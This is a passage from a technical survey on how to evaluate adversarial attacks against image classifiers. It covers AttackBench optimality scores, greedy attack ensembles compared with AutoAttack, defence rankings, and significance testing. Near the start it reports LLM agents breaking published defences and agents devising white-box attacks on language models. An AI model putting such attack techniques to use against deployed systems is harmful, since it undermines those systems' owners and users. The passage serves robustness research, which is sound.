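| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, where the difficulty is mostly ordinary programming. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version does not have. Such failures should become rarer as models get better at programming. At the last stage, the agent had a gradient that pointed in a misleading direction, and it never found the right fix. These failures are more relevant to the argument of Tramèr and colleagues.

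Some of the 51 defences had already been broken in published papers, which the models may have seen in training. This probably did not inflate the results much, because giving the agent the paper that described the attack did not significantly improve its success rate. The runs cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so a tester could afford to add one to a standard evaluation. The tester can confirm a reported success by measuring the defence's accuracy on the pictures the agent returns, but a failure could mean either that the defence is robust or that the attack was too weak.

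These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what newer models can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models, not defended image classifiers.

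## Scoring attacks over the whole range of perturbation sizes

When several attacks have passed these checks, a tester still needs a score to say which is strongest. Here are the smallest perturbations that two invented attacks found on the same five images, all of which the network classifies correctly when nobody attacks it:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
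| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | failed |

### Success rate, median and robustness curve

An attack's success rate at ε is the share of images for which it found an adversarial example within distance ε. At ε = 0.5, attack A's success rate is 60% and attack B's is 40%. At ε = 0.7, A's is still 60%, but B's is 80%. A paper that tested only at 0.5 would recommend A, and one that tested only at 0.7 would recommend B. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues) gives this sensitivity to ε as one reason results from different papers are hard to compare.

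AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, also counts images that the network misclassifies without an attack as successes with a perturbation size of zero. The success rate at ε = 0 is therefore the network's ordinary error rate, and robust accuracy at any ε is 100% minus the success rate at that ε.

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report the median perturbation size instead. A's median is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, so A looks better. But the median ignores how an attack did on the harder half of the images. B's median would still be 0.6 if it had broken the fifth image at 0.7. The mean can be even more misleading if we average only over successes. B's mean is then 0.45 and A's is 0.60, so B looks better because its average leaves out the hardest image, which it failed to break.

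A robustness curve keeps all this information by plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size:

| ε | Robust accuracy under A | Under B | Under the better of the two on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The curves for A and B cross, so neither attack is stronger at every ε. B's curve also never reaches zero, however large ε becomes. This is the warning sign from the test without a perturbation limit, and it is easy to see when the curve extends to large enough values of ε.

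### From the area under the curve to optimality

A ranking needs one number per attack, and the natural choice is the area under the robustness curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack. The tester has to choose a limit, ε₀, at which to stop measuring. To set it, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. In the example, these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. The robustness curve drawn from these perturbations reaches zero at 1.2, so ε₀ is 1.2.

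We can calculate the area without drawing the curve. Each image contributes the perturbation size that the attack needed, or ε₀ if the attack needed more than that or failed, and the area is the average of these contributions:

- A: (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.60
- B: (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.60
- Best of both: (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.56

Areas measured on different networks are not comparable, because they depend on ordinary accuracy. Suppose we add a sixth image that the network misclassifies without an attack. It contributes zero, so A's area drops from 0.60 to 0.50, although A has not become any stronger. Cinà and colleagues correct for this with a score they call local optimality:

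local optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for the best of all attacks)

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean images, and ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area under the accuracy curve for an attack that never succeeds below ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best result on every image and 0 if it never succeeds below ε₀. The AttackBench paper prints ρ(ε₀) in the formula but describes it as clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0), which must be the intended term because the best curve is zero at ε₀.

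For the original five images, ρ(0)·ε₀ is 1.2, so both attacks score (1.2 − 0.60) / (1.2 − 0.56) = 0.94. Adding the misclassified sixth image shrinks all three areas in the same proportion, so the scores stay at 0.94.

A and B score the same despite B's failure on the fifth image because the formula treats B as if it had needed a perturbation of 1.2 there, which is exactly what the best attack needed. How much a failure lowers an attack's score depends on the hardest image in the set. If we add an image that both attacks break at 2.4, then ε₀ doubles, A's score rises to 0.98 and B's falls to 0.85. B's failure now puts it 0.13 behind A because we added an image on which the two attacks did equally well.

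Local optimality applies to one network. Global optimality is its average over all the networks in the benchmark.

### What AttackBench found

AttackBench ran its 102 attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but their breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to only 650. The missing 165 would fit another run of all 33 ℓ∞ implementations on the five CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps the runs on one image at a time.

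These are the two highest-scoring attacks for each norm, with global optimality as a percentage:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, APGD-T 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-T 97.6, APGD 97.5 | APGD-T 99.2, PDPGD 98.2 |

FMN, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, FMN ties with PDPGD at 98.2%. Only σ-zero has a clear lead. No attack reached 100%, so under every norm, for some images another attack found a closer adversarial example than the top-scoring attack did.

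The averages also conceal large differences between networks. These are the local scores behind the ℓ0 results on CIFAR-10, from the extended version of AttackBench:

| Network | σ-zero | FMN | VFGA | PGD-ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.2 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 51.0 |
| Certified defence | 99.3 | 84.5 | 94.3 | 86.9 |
| Adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks | 99.2 | 83.4 | 74.2 | 42.6 |
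| k-Winners-Take-All | 96.7 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

PGD-ℓ0 averaged 66.7%, but it scored 91.0% on one network and 42.6% on another. FMN came second overall but only fourth on the certified network.

VFGA is a real case of the hidden failure in the worked example. On ImageNet it ranked third under ℓ0 with an optimality of 71.2%, ahead of PDPGD (53.6%) and PGD-ℓ0 (39.2%). But with no limit on the perturbation, VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of images, while PDPGD and PGD-ℓ0 succeeded on all of them. VFGA still scored higher because the perturbations it did find were small, and these outweighed its failures in the area. A tester who chose it by optimality alone would get an attack that fails on more than a third of images. AttackBench prints the unlimited success rate beside the optimality score, and a tester should read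 both.

An attack's optimality score doesn't depend on its speed, as long as it stays within 2,000 queries. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0% in 1,086 seconds, PDPGD 97.3% in 339 seconds, and EAD 90.7% in 78 seconds. EAD might well be the better choice for a quick look at a network under development.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so that the length of a step does not depend on the gradient's size, and that none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. This fits what Croce and Hein found about oversized logits and shrinking steps. But Cinà and colleagues compared complete attacks that differ in many ways, so their results cannot show how much each feature contributes. They also report that the best attacks only occasionally use momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each input value. This is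 weak guidance, because σ-zero uses Adam by default and APGD uses momentum under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Three of the benchmark's designers also worked on σ-zero, and two others worked on DDN, both of which are among the winning attacks. This overlap matters more for choices that involve judgement, such as which attacks to include and how many queries to allow, than for the measured distances, which it gives no particular reason to doubt. It would be good to see another group repeat the ranking.

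### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. APGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in its designers' code and 25.6% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts at each perturbation limit, which is five in ART and one in the original code.

The query counts make this plausible. If one start takes about 200 queries, five take 1,000 at each perturbation limit, so a total of 2,000 covers only two limits. The ℓ1 search begins at a limit of 10, so after two runs it could have got no lower than 5. However, the restarts may not be the whole explanation, because ART's version used only 1,176 queries per image on average, fewer than the original's 1,530, so it did not reach the 2,000-query maximum on every image.

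ART's version still succeeded on 98.8% of images when the perturbation had no limit, so a tester who looked only at that success rate would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Here the problem shows up in the optimality, which is the reverse of the VFGA case.

APGD also varied between two good sources. On ImageNet, the original code and AdvLib, a library by two of AttackBench's designers, gave very different scores:

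| Norm on ImageNet | APGD, original code | APGD, AdvLib |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 36.2 | 95.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 39.1 | 97.0 |

The original ran with the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss by default. Cinà and colleagues report this difference but do not test whether it caused the gap. On CIFAR-10 the two versions gave similar scores under both norms, so the difference in loss does not always produce a gap.

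Most of the high-ranking implementations came from Foolbox, AdvLib and the original repositories. Results from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust were less consistent. For example, EAD under ℓ1 scored 70.0% in Foolbox and 53.3% in ART.

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three crashes:

- The original code for the attack by Brendel and colleagues crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified after the first stage.
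- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because the code then looks for an entry that does not exist.
- FMN under ℓ0 in Foolbox can crash in the projection step for a similar reason.

Some failures are harder to notice than a crash. The Foolbox version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues ran without crashing, but it succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images with no perturbation limit, and its optimality was between 31% and 38%. It used about 660 queries per image under ℓ1 and ℓ2, a third of what it was allowed. An attack built for reliability should not fail this often, so the low score probably reflects this code or its default settings rather than the method. Before dismissing an attack because of its rank, a tester should check that its success rate with no perturbation limit is close to 100%.

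### Building an ensemble one attack at a time

Since different attacks work best on different images, several together should come closer to the best curve than any one of them, but running them all takes many queries. In the pool that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026, each attack can have one ordinary run, nine runs aimed at particular wrong labels and, in most cases, five restarts. Under ℓ∞ this comes to 60 runs of 1,000 queries each, or 60,000 queries per image.

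Scionis and colleagues therefore look for a smaller combination. They run the whole pool once on 17 training networks, with 1,000 images per network, and record the smallest perturbation found so far as each run proceeds. From these records they can work out how any combination of shorter runs would have scored, without attacking the networks again. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
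2. For every run, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise average optimality, and divide the gain by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total budget is used up or no increase helps.

Suppose 100 more queries for FMN would add 0.4 points of optimality, and 500 more for APGD would add 1.5 points. FMN gets its queries first because it gains 0.4 points per 100 queries and APGD gains 0.3, even though APGD's total gain is larger.

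This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it adds the best next attack at each step and never removes one. An early choice can become wasteful once other attacks are added, so the final ensemble may not be the best possible one. But each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can continue a 4,000-query run to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

At 12,000 queries, the procedure divides the budget like this:

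| Norm | Largest share | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 8,500 | PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | modified APGD, 9,000 | PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD, 6,100 | ALMA 3,000, modified APGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | modified APGD, 7,500 | PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN was in the pool under ℓ2 but received no queries, although it ranked first in AttackBench under that norm. An attack can have the best average and still add nothing to an ensemble if the other members already break the same images with equally small perturbations, so a ranking of single attacks is a poor guide to which ones to combine.

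### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks that they had not used to divide the queries. They drew AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten perturbation sizes with straight lines.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Average optimality, 4,000 queries | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Average optimality, 12,000 queries | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
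| Networks where 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack over the curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Networks where they did so at the usual limit | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gains are clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network at the usual perturbation limit, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the ensemble with 4,000 queries, and 15.5% under the ensemble with 12,000. A leaderboard based on AutoAttack would overstate this network's robustness by almost five percentage points.

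Under ℓ∞, by contrast, AutoAttack was stronger at the usual limit on eight of the 13 networks, including all five for ImageNet. It tied with the ensemble on four more and was weaker on one, by 0.2 points. Its lead on the eight networks was small, between 0.1 and 0.9 points, where 0.1 points is a single image. But on the network where it led by the most, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32.2% with an average of 3,244 queries per image, while the ensemble reduced it to 33.1% with 12,000.

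Scionis and colleagues rightly point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, which concentrates on a single perturbation limit, while they chose their ensembles for the whole curve. This also means that researchers have little reason to replace AutoAttack if they want to know robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, the numbers most papers report, but they do have reason to replace it if they want the whole curve or are testing under ℓ2.

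The comparison over the whole curve is biased in the other direction, against AutoAttack. Both sides are scored against the best curve, which comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles and leaves out AutoAttack's successes. An ensemble that used the entire pool would score 100% by definition. The straight lines between measured points also make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve sags below them. The average differences under ℓ1 and ℓ2 are probably too large for this to explain, but under ℓ∞ the difference at 12,000 queries is only about 0.3 points.

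The ensembles scored almost the same on training and held-out networks, with average gaps below 0.4 points, so the division of queries does not seem to be overfitted. However, seven of the 13 held-out networks are closely related to a training network from the same designers and for the same image collection. A network with an unfamiliar kind of defence would be a harder test.

### Ranking defences by their curves

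The same curves can also rank defences by comparing each one with a defence frontier. Scionis and colleagues build this frontier from the largest perturbation that the ensemble needed for each image on any of the networks. A network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Suppose the ensemble needs perturbations of size 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 to fool network P on five images, which gives an area of 0.56. On the same images, it needs 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 to fool network Q, which gives 0.50. Taking the larger value for each image gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2, with an area of 0.64. P therefore scores 0.56 / 0.64 = 0.88 and Q scores 0.50 / 0.64 = 0.78. P scores below 1 because Q is more robust on the first and third images.

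Unlike AttackBench's optimality, this index does not correct for clean accuracy. An image that the network gets wrong even without an attack counts as zero and lowers the score, which is reasonable when the aim is to judge the network.

The highest scores on CIFAR-10 were 72.2% under ℓ0, 81.9% under ℓ1, 82.0% under ℓ2 and 87.7% under ℓ∞, each from a different network. The ranking of the networks hardly depended on the number of queries. The 4,000-query and 12,000-query ensembles gave the same ranking in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. The largest changes came under ℓ0, where one network trained against sparse perturbations dropped from 60.3% to 56.8%, and from third place to fourth.

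The index does not require a perturbation limit, but it still involves a judgement about which perturbation sizes matter. The measurement runs to the end of the frontier, where every network's curve has reached zero. The area under a curve therefore equals the average perturbation size that the ensemble needed, and the index ranks networks by that average. A few images that are still classified correctly under very large perturbations can outweigh many that are misclassified under small ones.

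This happens with the two CIFAR-10 networks whose ℓ2 curves cross. The one trained against three norms scores 60.4% and the one trained against ℓ∞ changes scores 59.5%, although the second is 12 points ahead at the usual limit of 0.5. A tester who believes that attackers will stay near 0.5 should choose the network with the lower score. Scionis and colleagues make the same point about areas in general, and advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application.

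### Rejecting a weak candidate early

A tester can reject a candidate network after 4,000 queries if its curve lies below that of a fully tested, established network at every perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues show this with two CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞. At a limit of 8/255, the candidate had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after 4,000 queries, and the established network had 66.7% after 12,000. The candidate's curve was lower at every perturbation size, so the tester could reject it with a third of the queries. If the curves cross or nearly touch, the tester has to continue testing.

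The argument is about measured robustness, and the established network's curve is also only an upper bound on its true robustness. If that network masks its gradients, its curve may be far too high, and good candidates will fail against a standard that no network meets. The ensembles' gradient-based attacks are poorly suited to detecting this, so a tester should at least run a black-box attack on a network before using it as the reference.

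### How the scores depend on the pool

An attack's optimality measures its distance from the best result in the pool, and nobody knows how far that result is from the true minimum. Adding an attack to the pool can lower every other attack's score and even change the ranking. Attacks A and B from the earlier example tie at 0.94. Suppose a third attack breaks the fifth image, which neither A nor B handles well, at 0.75, but does no better than they do on the other images. The limit ε₀ then drops from 1.2 to 0.75, and A scores 0.89 while B scores 0.86.

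Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench for such updates. It stores the smallest perturbation for each image under a code computed from the image's contents, so researchers can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. A published optimality score therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks in the pool.

The problem is worst when the whole pool fails in the same way. One of AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 networks uses k-Winners-Take-All, which Tramèr and colleagues broke with far more computation than AttackBench's 2,000 queries allow. All four ℓ0 attacks in the earlier table scored at least 87.5% on that network. Their scores could be this high whether they all searched well or all got stuck at similar distances.

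The pool for ℓ0 is also small, with six implementations of five attacks, compared with 42 implementations for ℓ2. It omits Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD, two of the strongest attacks when the number of changed pixels is limited. σ-zero's near-perfect scores are therefore less impressive than they look.

### Two verdicts on σ-zero

σ-zero is close to the best known ℓ0 attack on AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks, but it did badly at the 20-pixel limit in the GRS tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The results differ even on similar networks. Both benchmarks include a network trained with the same 2023 method. σ-zero scored 99.8% on AttackBench's version, but on the other version it failed to break 3.6 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack did.

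Three differences between the tests could explain this: the attack's goal, the unit it counts and the number of steps.

σ-zero looks for the smallest number of changes, while most of its rivals in the GRS tests look for any success within the pixel limit. An attack that knows the limit can use all of it from the start. But the goal is unlikely to be the main cause. σ-zero won nearly all of its designers' own tests at fixed limits on colour values. And PGD-ℓ0, which does aim for a fixed number of pixels, left between 15% and 30% of images unbroken on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, not much better than σ-zero's 19% to 37%.

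Too few steps for σ-zero can't explain the reversal either, because it ran for 10,000 steps in the GRS tests, ten times as many as in AttackBench. But the other attacks also ran longer, so the reversal may be partly because some of them were still far from their best results after 2,000 queries.

The mismatch between σ-zero's colour values and the pixels counted in the GRS tests has the most support. If this is the cause, the handicap should be large when the pixel limit is tight and small when there are pixels to spare. The results mostly follow that pattern:

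| Network | Pixel limit | Unbroken by σ-zero | Unbroken by sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no robustness training | 5 | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no robustness training | 10 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | 20 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 | 20 | 37.1% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | 50 | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 50 | 8.1% | 7.6% |
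| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 | 50 | 37.2% | 28.4% |

On the two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, where changing 50 pixels is enough to make the network misclassify more than 90% of images, σ-zero did about as well as the whole ensemble, so it is not a weak search in general. On the XCiT network, where many images are still classified correctly at the same limit, it fell behind again.

This evidence is still indirect, because the networks differ in more than how tight the limit is. A direct test would change σ-zero's formula to add up the three colour changes in a pixel before deciding whether the pixel counts, and rerun it on the CIFAR-10 networks. If the gap closed, the unit would be the cause.

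The choice also affects the ranking of defences. sTRADES appears to have the highest Defense Optimality Index under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, but gradient-based attacks do badly on it. At 20 pixels, σ-zero left 85.8% of its images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 61.4%. sTRADES probably deserves first place, since sparse-AutoAttack also left more images unbroken on it than on any other CIFAR-10 network in the GRS tests at 20 pixels. But its score of 72.2% is probably too high, because the ℓ0 ensembles of Scionis and colleagues contain only gradient-based attacks, and σ-zero gets most of their queries. The perturbation sizes found for sTRADES also help to set the defence frontier, so if they are too large, the ℓ0 scores of the other 19 networks are too low.

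## Deciding whether a difference between attacks is real

On the sTRADES network, σ-zero left 86% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 61%, a difference large enough to conclude that Sparse-RS did better without a statistical test. Most claimed improvements are much smaller and might reverse on another set of test images.

### Sampling error and the size of claimed wins

Test images are a sample of all the images a network could meet. Suppose an attack would leave a share r of all those images unbroken. The share it leaves on n random images will typically miss r by about √(r(1 − r)/n), the standard error. When r is 50%, this gives:

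| Images | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

AutoAttack's first corrections of more than 10 points were far outside these ranges, but newer attacks lower robust accuracy by much less. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested a new attack, PMA, on 29 leading networks from RobustBench. They report that PMA left robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.22 points lower than the best rival single attack did, and that PMA combined with a version of APGD-T beat AutoAttack by 0.02 to 0.15 points. Even the largest of these gaps is less than half the standard error for 10,000 images. For one CIFAR-100 network, they list a gap of 0.10 points, but the two accuracies, 38.93% and 38.92%, differ by only one image.

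These standard errors are for a single attack's score, though. When two attacks run on the same images, much of the error cancels out in the difference between their scores, because a set of images that is unusually easy to attack lowers robust accuracy under both.

### The exact McNemar test

Only the images on which two attacks disagree tell us which is better. In the tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sparse-AutoAttack left 5.6% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images unbroken on a WideResNet trained by Cui and colleagues' method, and GRS left 3.4%. Behind these percentages are four groups of images:

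| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Both attacks broke it, or the network misclassified it anyway | 939 |
| Neither attack broke it | 29 |
| Only GRS broke it | 27 |
| Only sparse-AutoAttack broke it | 5 |

If the attacks were equally good, each of the 32 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. If b is the larger count and c the smaller:

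p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), for i from 0 to c

C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the disagreements. If the counts are equal, p is 1. For 27 against 5, the sum is 242,825 out of about 4.29 billion equally likely sequences, so p is about 0.0001.

A test that ignored the pairing would treat 5.6% and 3.4% as results from two separate sets of 1,000 images and give a p-value of about 0.02. The standard error of the difference is 0.93 points without pairing and 0.56 with it. A reader with only the two percentages can't run the paired test.

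On an ordinary ResNet with a limit of five pixels, GRS left 6.0% of 2,000 images unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 5.7%. GRS alone broke 14 images and sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 20, so p is about 0.4. The attacks could still differ, since a 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 points in favor of GRS to 0.9 points in favor of sparse-AutoAttack.

### Small leads and large samples

If one attack succeeds on five images where the other fails, and the other never succeeds where the first fails, p = 0.063. With six such images, p = 0.031. A lead of five images or fewer therefore can't be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, whatever happens on the other images. Assuming that Xie and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, their ensemble led AutoAttack by five images or fewer on four of ten CIFAR-10 networks.

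But their ensemble led on all 29 networks, so it is probably slightly stronger, although the 29 results are not independent because many of the networks share test images and design features. The ensemble also took a quarter of AutoAttack's running time, which is the more useful finding.

*Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles* (2017) prefers a less strict version of the test, called mid-p, when there are few disagreements. This version counts only half the probability of the observed split, so a split of five to none gives a p-value of 0.031 instead of 0.063. A tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

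*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that a small test set can reliably detect only large differences. If two attacks run on the same images disagree on a share d of them and the true gap is g, a test needs roughly 8d/g² images to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05. Attacks that disagree on 0.5% of images and differ by 0.1 percentage points would need 8 × 0.005 / 0.001² = 40,000 images, four times the CIFAR-10 test set. With disagreement on 3% of images and a gap of one percentage point, 2,400 are enough.

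### Random seeds

The McNemar test compares two particular runs, so if an attack involves chance, another seed could give a different result. On one robust ImageNet ResNet-50, GRS left 7.7%, 7.6% and 8.5% of images unbroken with three seeds, while sparse-AutoAttack left 7.6%. GRS therefore matched sparse-AutoAttack with the second seed but left almost a percentage point more images unbroken with the third.

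The variation between runs also depends on the test. *Square Attack* (2019) reports ten runs on 1,000 handwritten digits with one robust network. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.1 points under ℓ∞ and 1.4 points under ℓ2.

Even when an attack's results barely vary between seeds, its lead over another attack still has sampling error from the choice of test images. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), a learned search rule lowered robust accuracy under a version of PGD by 0.13 to 0.15 points on four defences, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 over four runs, so luck with the seed can't explain the gain. But 0.15 points on 10,000 images is only 15 images, and the p-value depends on how many images each attack broke that the other didn't. It is 0.00006 if those counts were 15 and 0, but about 0.17 if they were 60 and 45.

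Reporting only the best of several runs makes an attack look stronger than it is. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the lowest of five scores will typically be about 0.6 points below the average. Counting an image as broken if any run breaks it lowers the score further. This is a legitimate attack, but it is an ensemble, so its computation must include every run. For example, two seeds of the earlier version of GRS together left 55.8% of images unbroken on the sTRADES network, compared with 58.0% for the first seed alone. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* correctly counts 6 units of computation for the pair instead of 3. A competing attack should be allowed the same total to use on its own restarts.

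Robust accuracy also depends on the random seed used to train the network. When Zhong and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse-robust network three times each, robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points. A comparison of attacks can treat the trained networks as fixed, but showing that one training method is better than another requires several networks trained with each.

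Picking the best training seed may not help on new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites work by Jordan in which seeds' ordinary accuracy on one test set had a correlation of only 3.1% with their accuracy on another. In the paper's own experiments on certified robustness, the correlation was 96.3% or 45.5%, depending on the dataset.

### Tuning and held-out data

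Tuning an attack on the images used for the final comparison has the same effect as picking the best seed. Suppose nine settings are equally good and chance independently moves each one's score by about 0.7 points. The best of the nine will look about one point better than it is. Running it on new images removes this advantage.

The designers of GRS chose its last three settings by comparing nine variants on 500 ImageNet images and two networks. They then measured the improvement over the earlier version on 1,000 other images:

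| Network | Gain on tuning images (points) | Gain on new images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | not used | 1.6 |
| XCiT-S12 | not used | 1.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | not used | 0.9 |

The average gain on the two tuning networks was about 2.5 points on both sets of images, so there is no sign of overfitting to the images. The gains were smaller on the other three networks, and the gain on the last of these could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The settings may therefore suit the tuning networks slightly better than others, but five networks are too few to be sure.

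A fair test needs new networks as well as new images, so Scionis and colleagues held out 13 of their 30 networks. The CIFAR-10 tests of GRS used new images but included the three networks on which its designers had tuned it. GRS still lost to sparse-AutoAttack on one of those three, the ℓ2-trained network.

### Many comparisons at once

If two equally good attacks were compared in 18 independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 60%. The Bonferroni correction, which *Signs of Struggle* (2025) uses to compare three text classifiers, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 18 main settings of the GRS comparison, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028. Six of GRS's eight significant wins over sparse-AutoAttack remain significant at this threshold, as does its one significant loss. The other two wins are on an ℓ2-trained WideResNet (28 images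 to 13) and the ImageNet XCiT network (50 to 30).

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also adds up the counts over the four robust ImageNet networks. GRS alone broke 90 images and sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 60, which gives p = 0.018. This p-value is probably too small, because the total counts the same 1,000 images four times, and an image that one attack breaks more easily on one network may also be easier for it on the others. The result also depends on the XCiT network. Without it, the counts are 40 and 30, and p is about 0.3.

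### Choices that favour one's own attack

Even a correct test can give a misleading answer if the designers of an attack choose the conditions. They know their own attack well and usually run other attacks with default settings. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that the transfer attack MI-FGSM used 10 iterations and later papers adopted the same number. In the paper's tests of seven attacks, the best number varied, and VMI-FGSM kept improving as the number rose, so a comparison at 10 iterations puts it at a disadvantage.

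Giving every attack the same setting isn't always fair. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a parameter, κ, that controls how far it pushes an example past the boundary between two labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) set κ to zero because the other attacks had no such parameter, but acknowledged that real attackers might prefer a large value. Its ranking of the attacks therefore applies only to the settings it used.

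Comparing a new attack with a shortened version of a rival can easily create a false lead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB, and got robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. A new attack no stronger than the full AutoAttack could therefore beat this version by about 0.5 points, which is more than three times the largest lead that Xie and colleagues' pair of attacks had over AutoAttack.

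The choice of networks can matter even more. In the GRS comparison, GRS significantly beat sparse-AutoAttack on four of the five ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks. In four other tests, on the ordinary network at two pixel limits and on two of the ℓ2-trained networks, it tied three times and lost once. A paper that reported only four of the comparison's 13 results could therefore have shown GRS winning every time or not at all.

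The stopping point can also change which attack appears stronger. On robust ImageNet networks, the earlier version of GRS led Sparse-RS at first but then slowed down, and by 10,000 steps it was 0.5 and 0.2 points behind on the two ResNet-50 networks. A shorter test would have put GRS ahead. Plotting the results against steps also makes GRS look better than it is, since each of its steps takes three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, recommends running attacks until their success rates level off. When that takes too long, the whole curve of success against computation is more informative than its last point.

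Testers should also fix the number of images in advance. If they check the p-value after every 1,000 images, up to 10,000, and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05, two equally good attacks will appear to differ in nearly 20% of tests.

### What to report

A comparison of attacks should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and recalculate p:

- **Threat model and unit:** the norm, the perturbation limit and the valid range of values. Under ℓ0, say whether the limit counts pixels or colour values.
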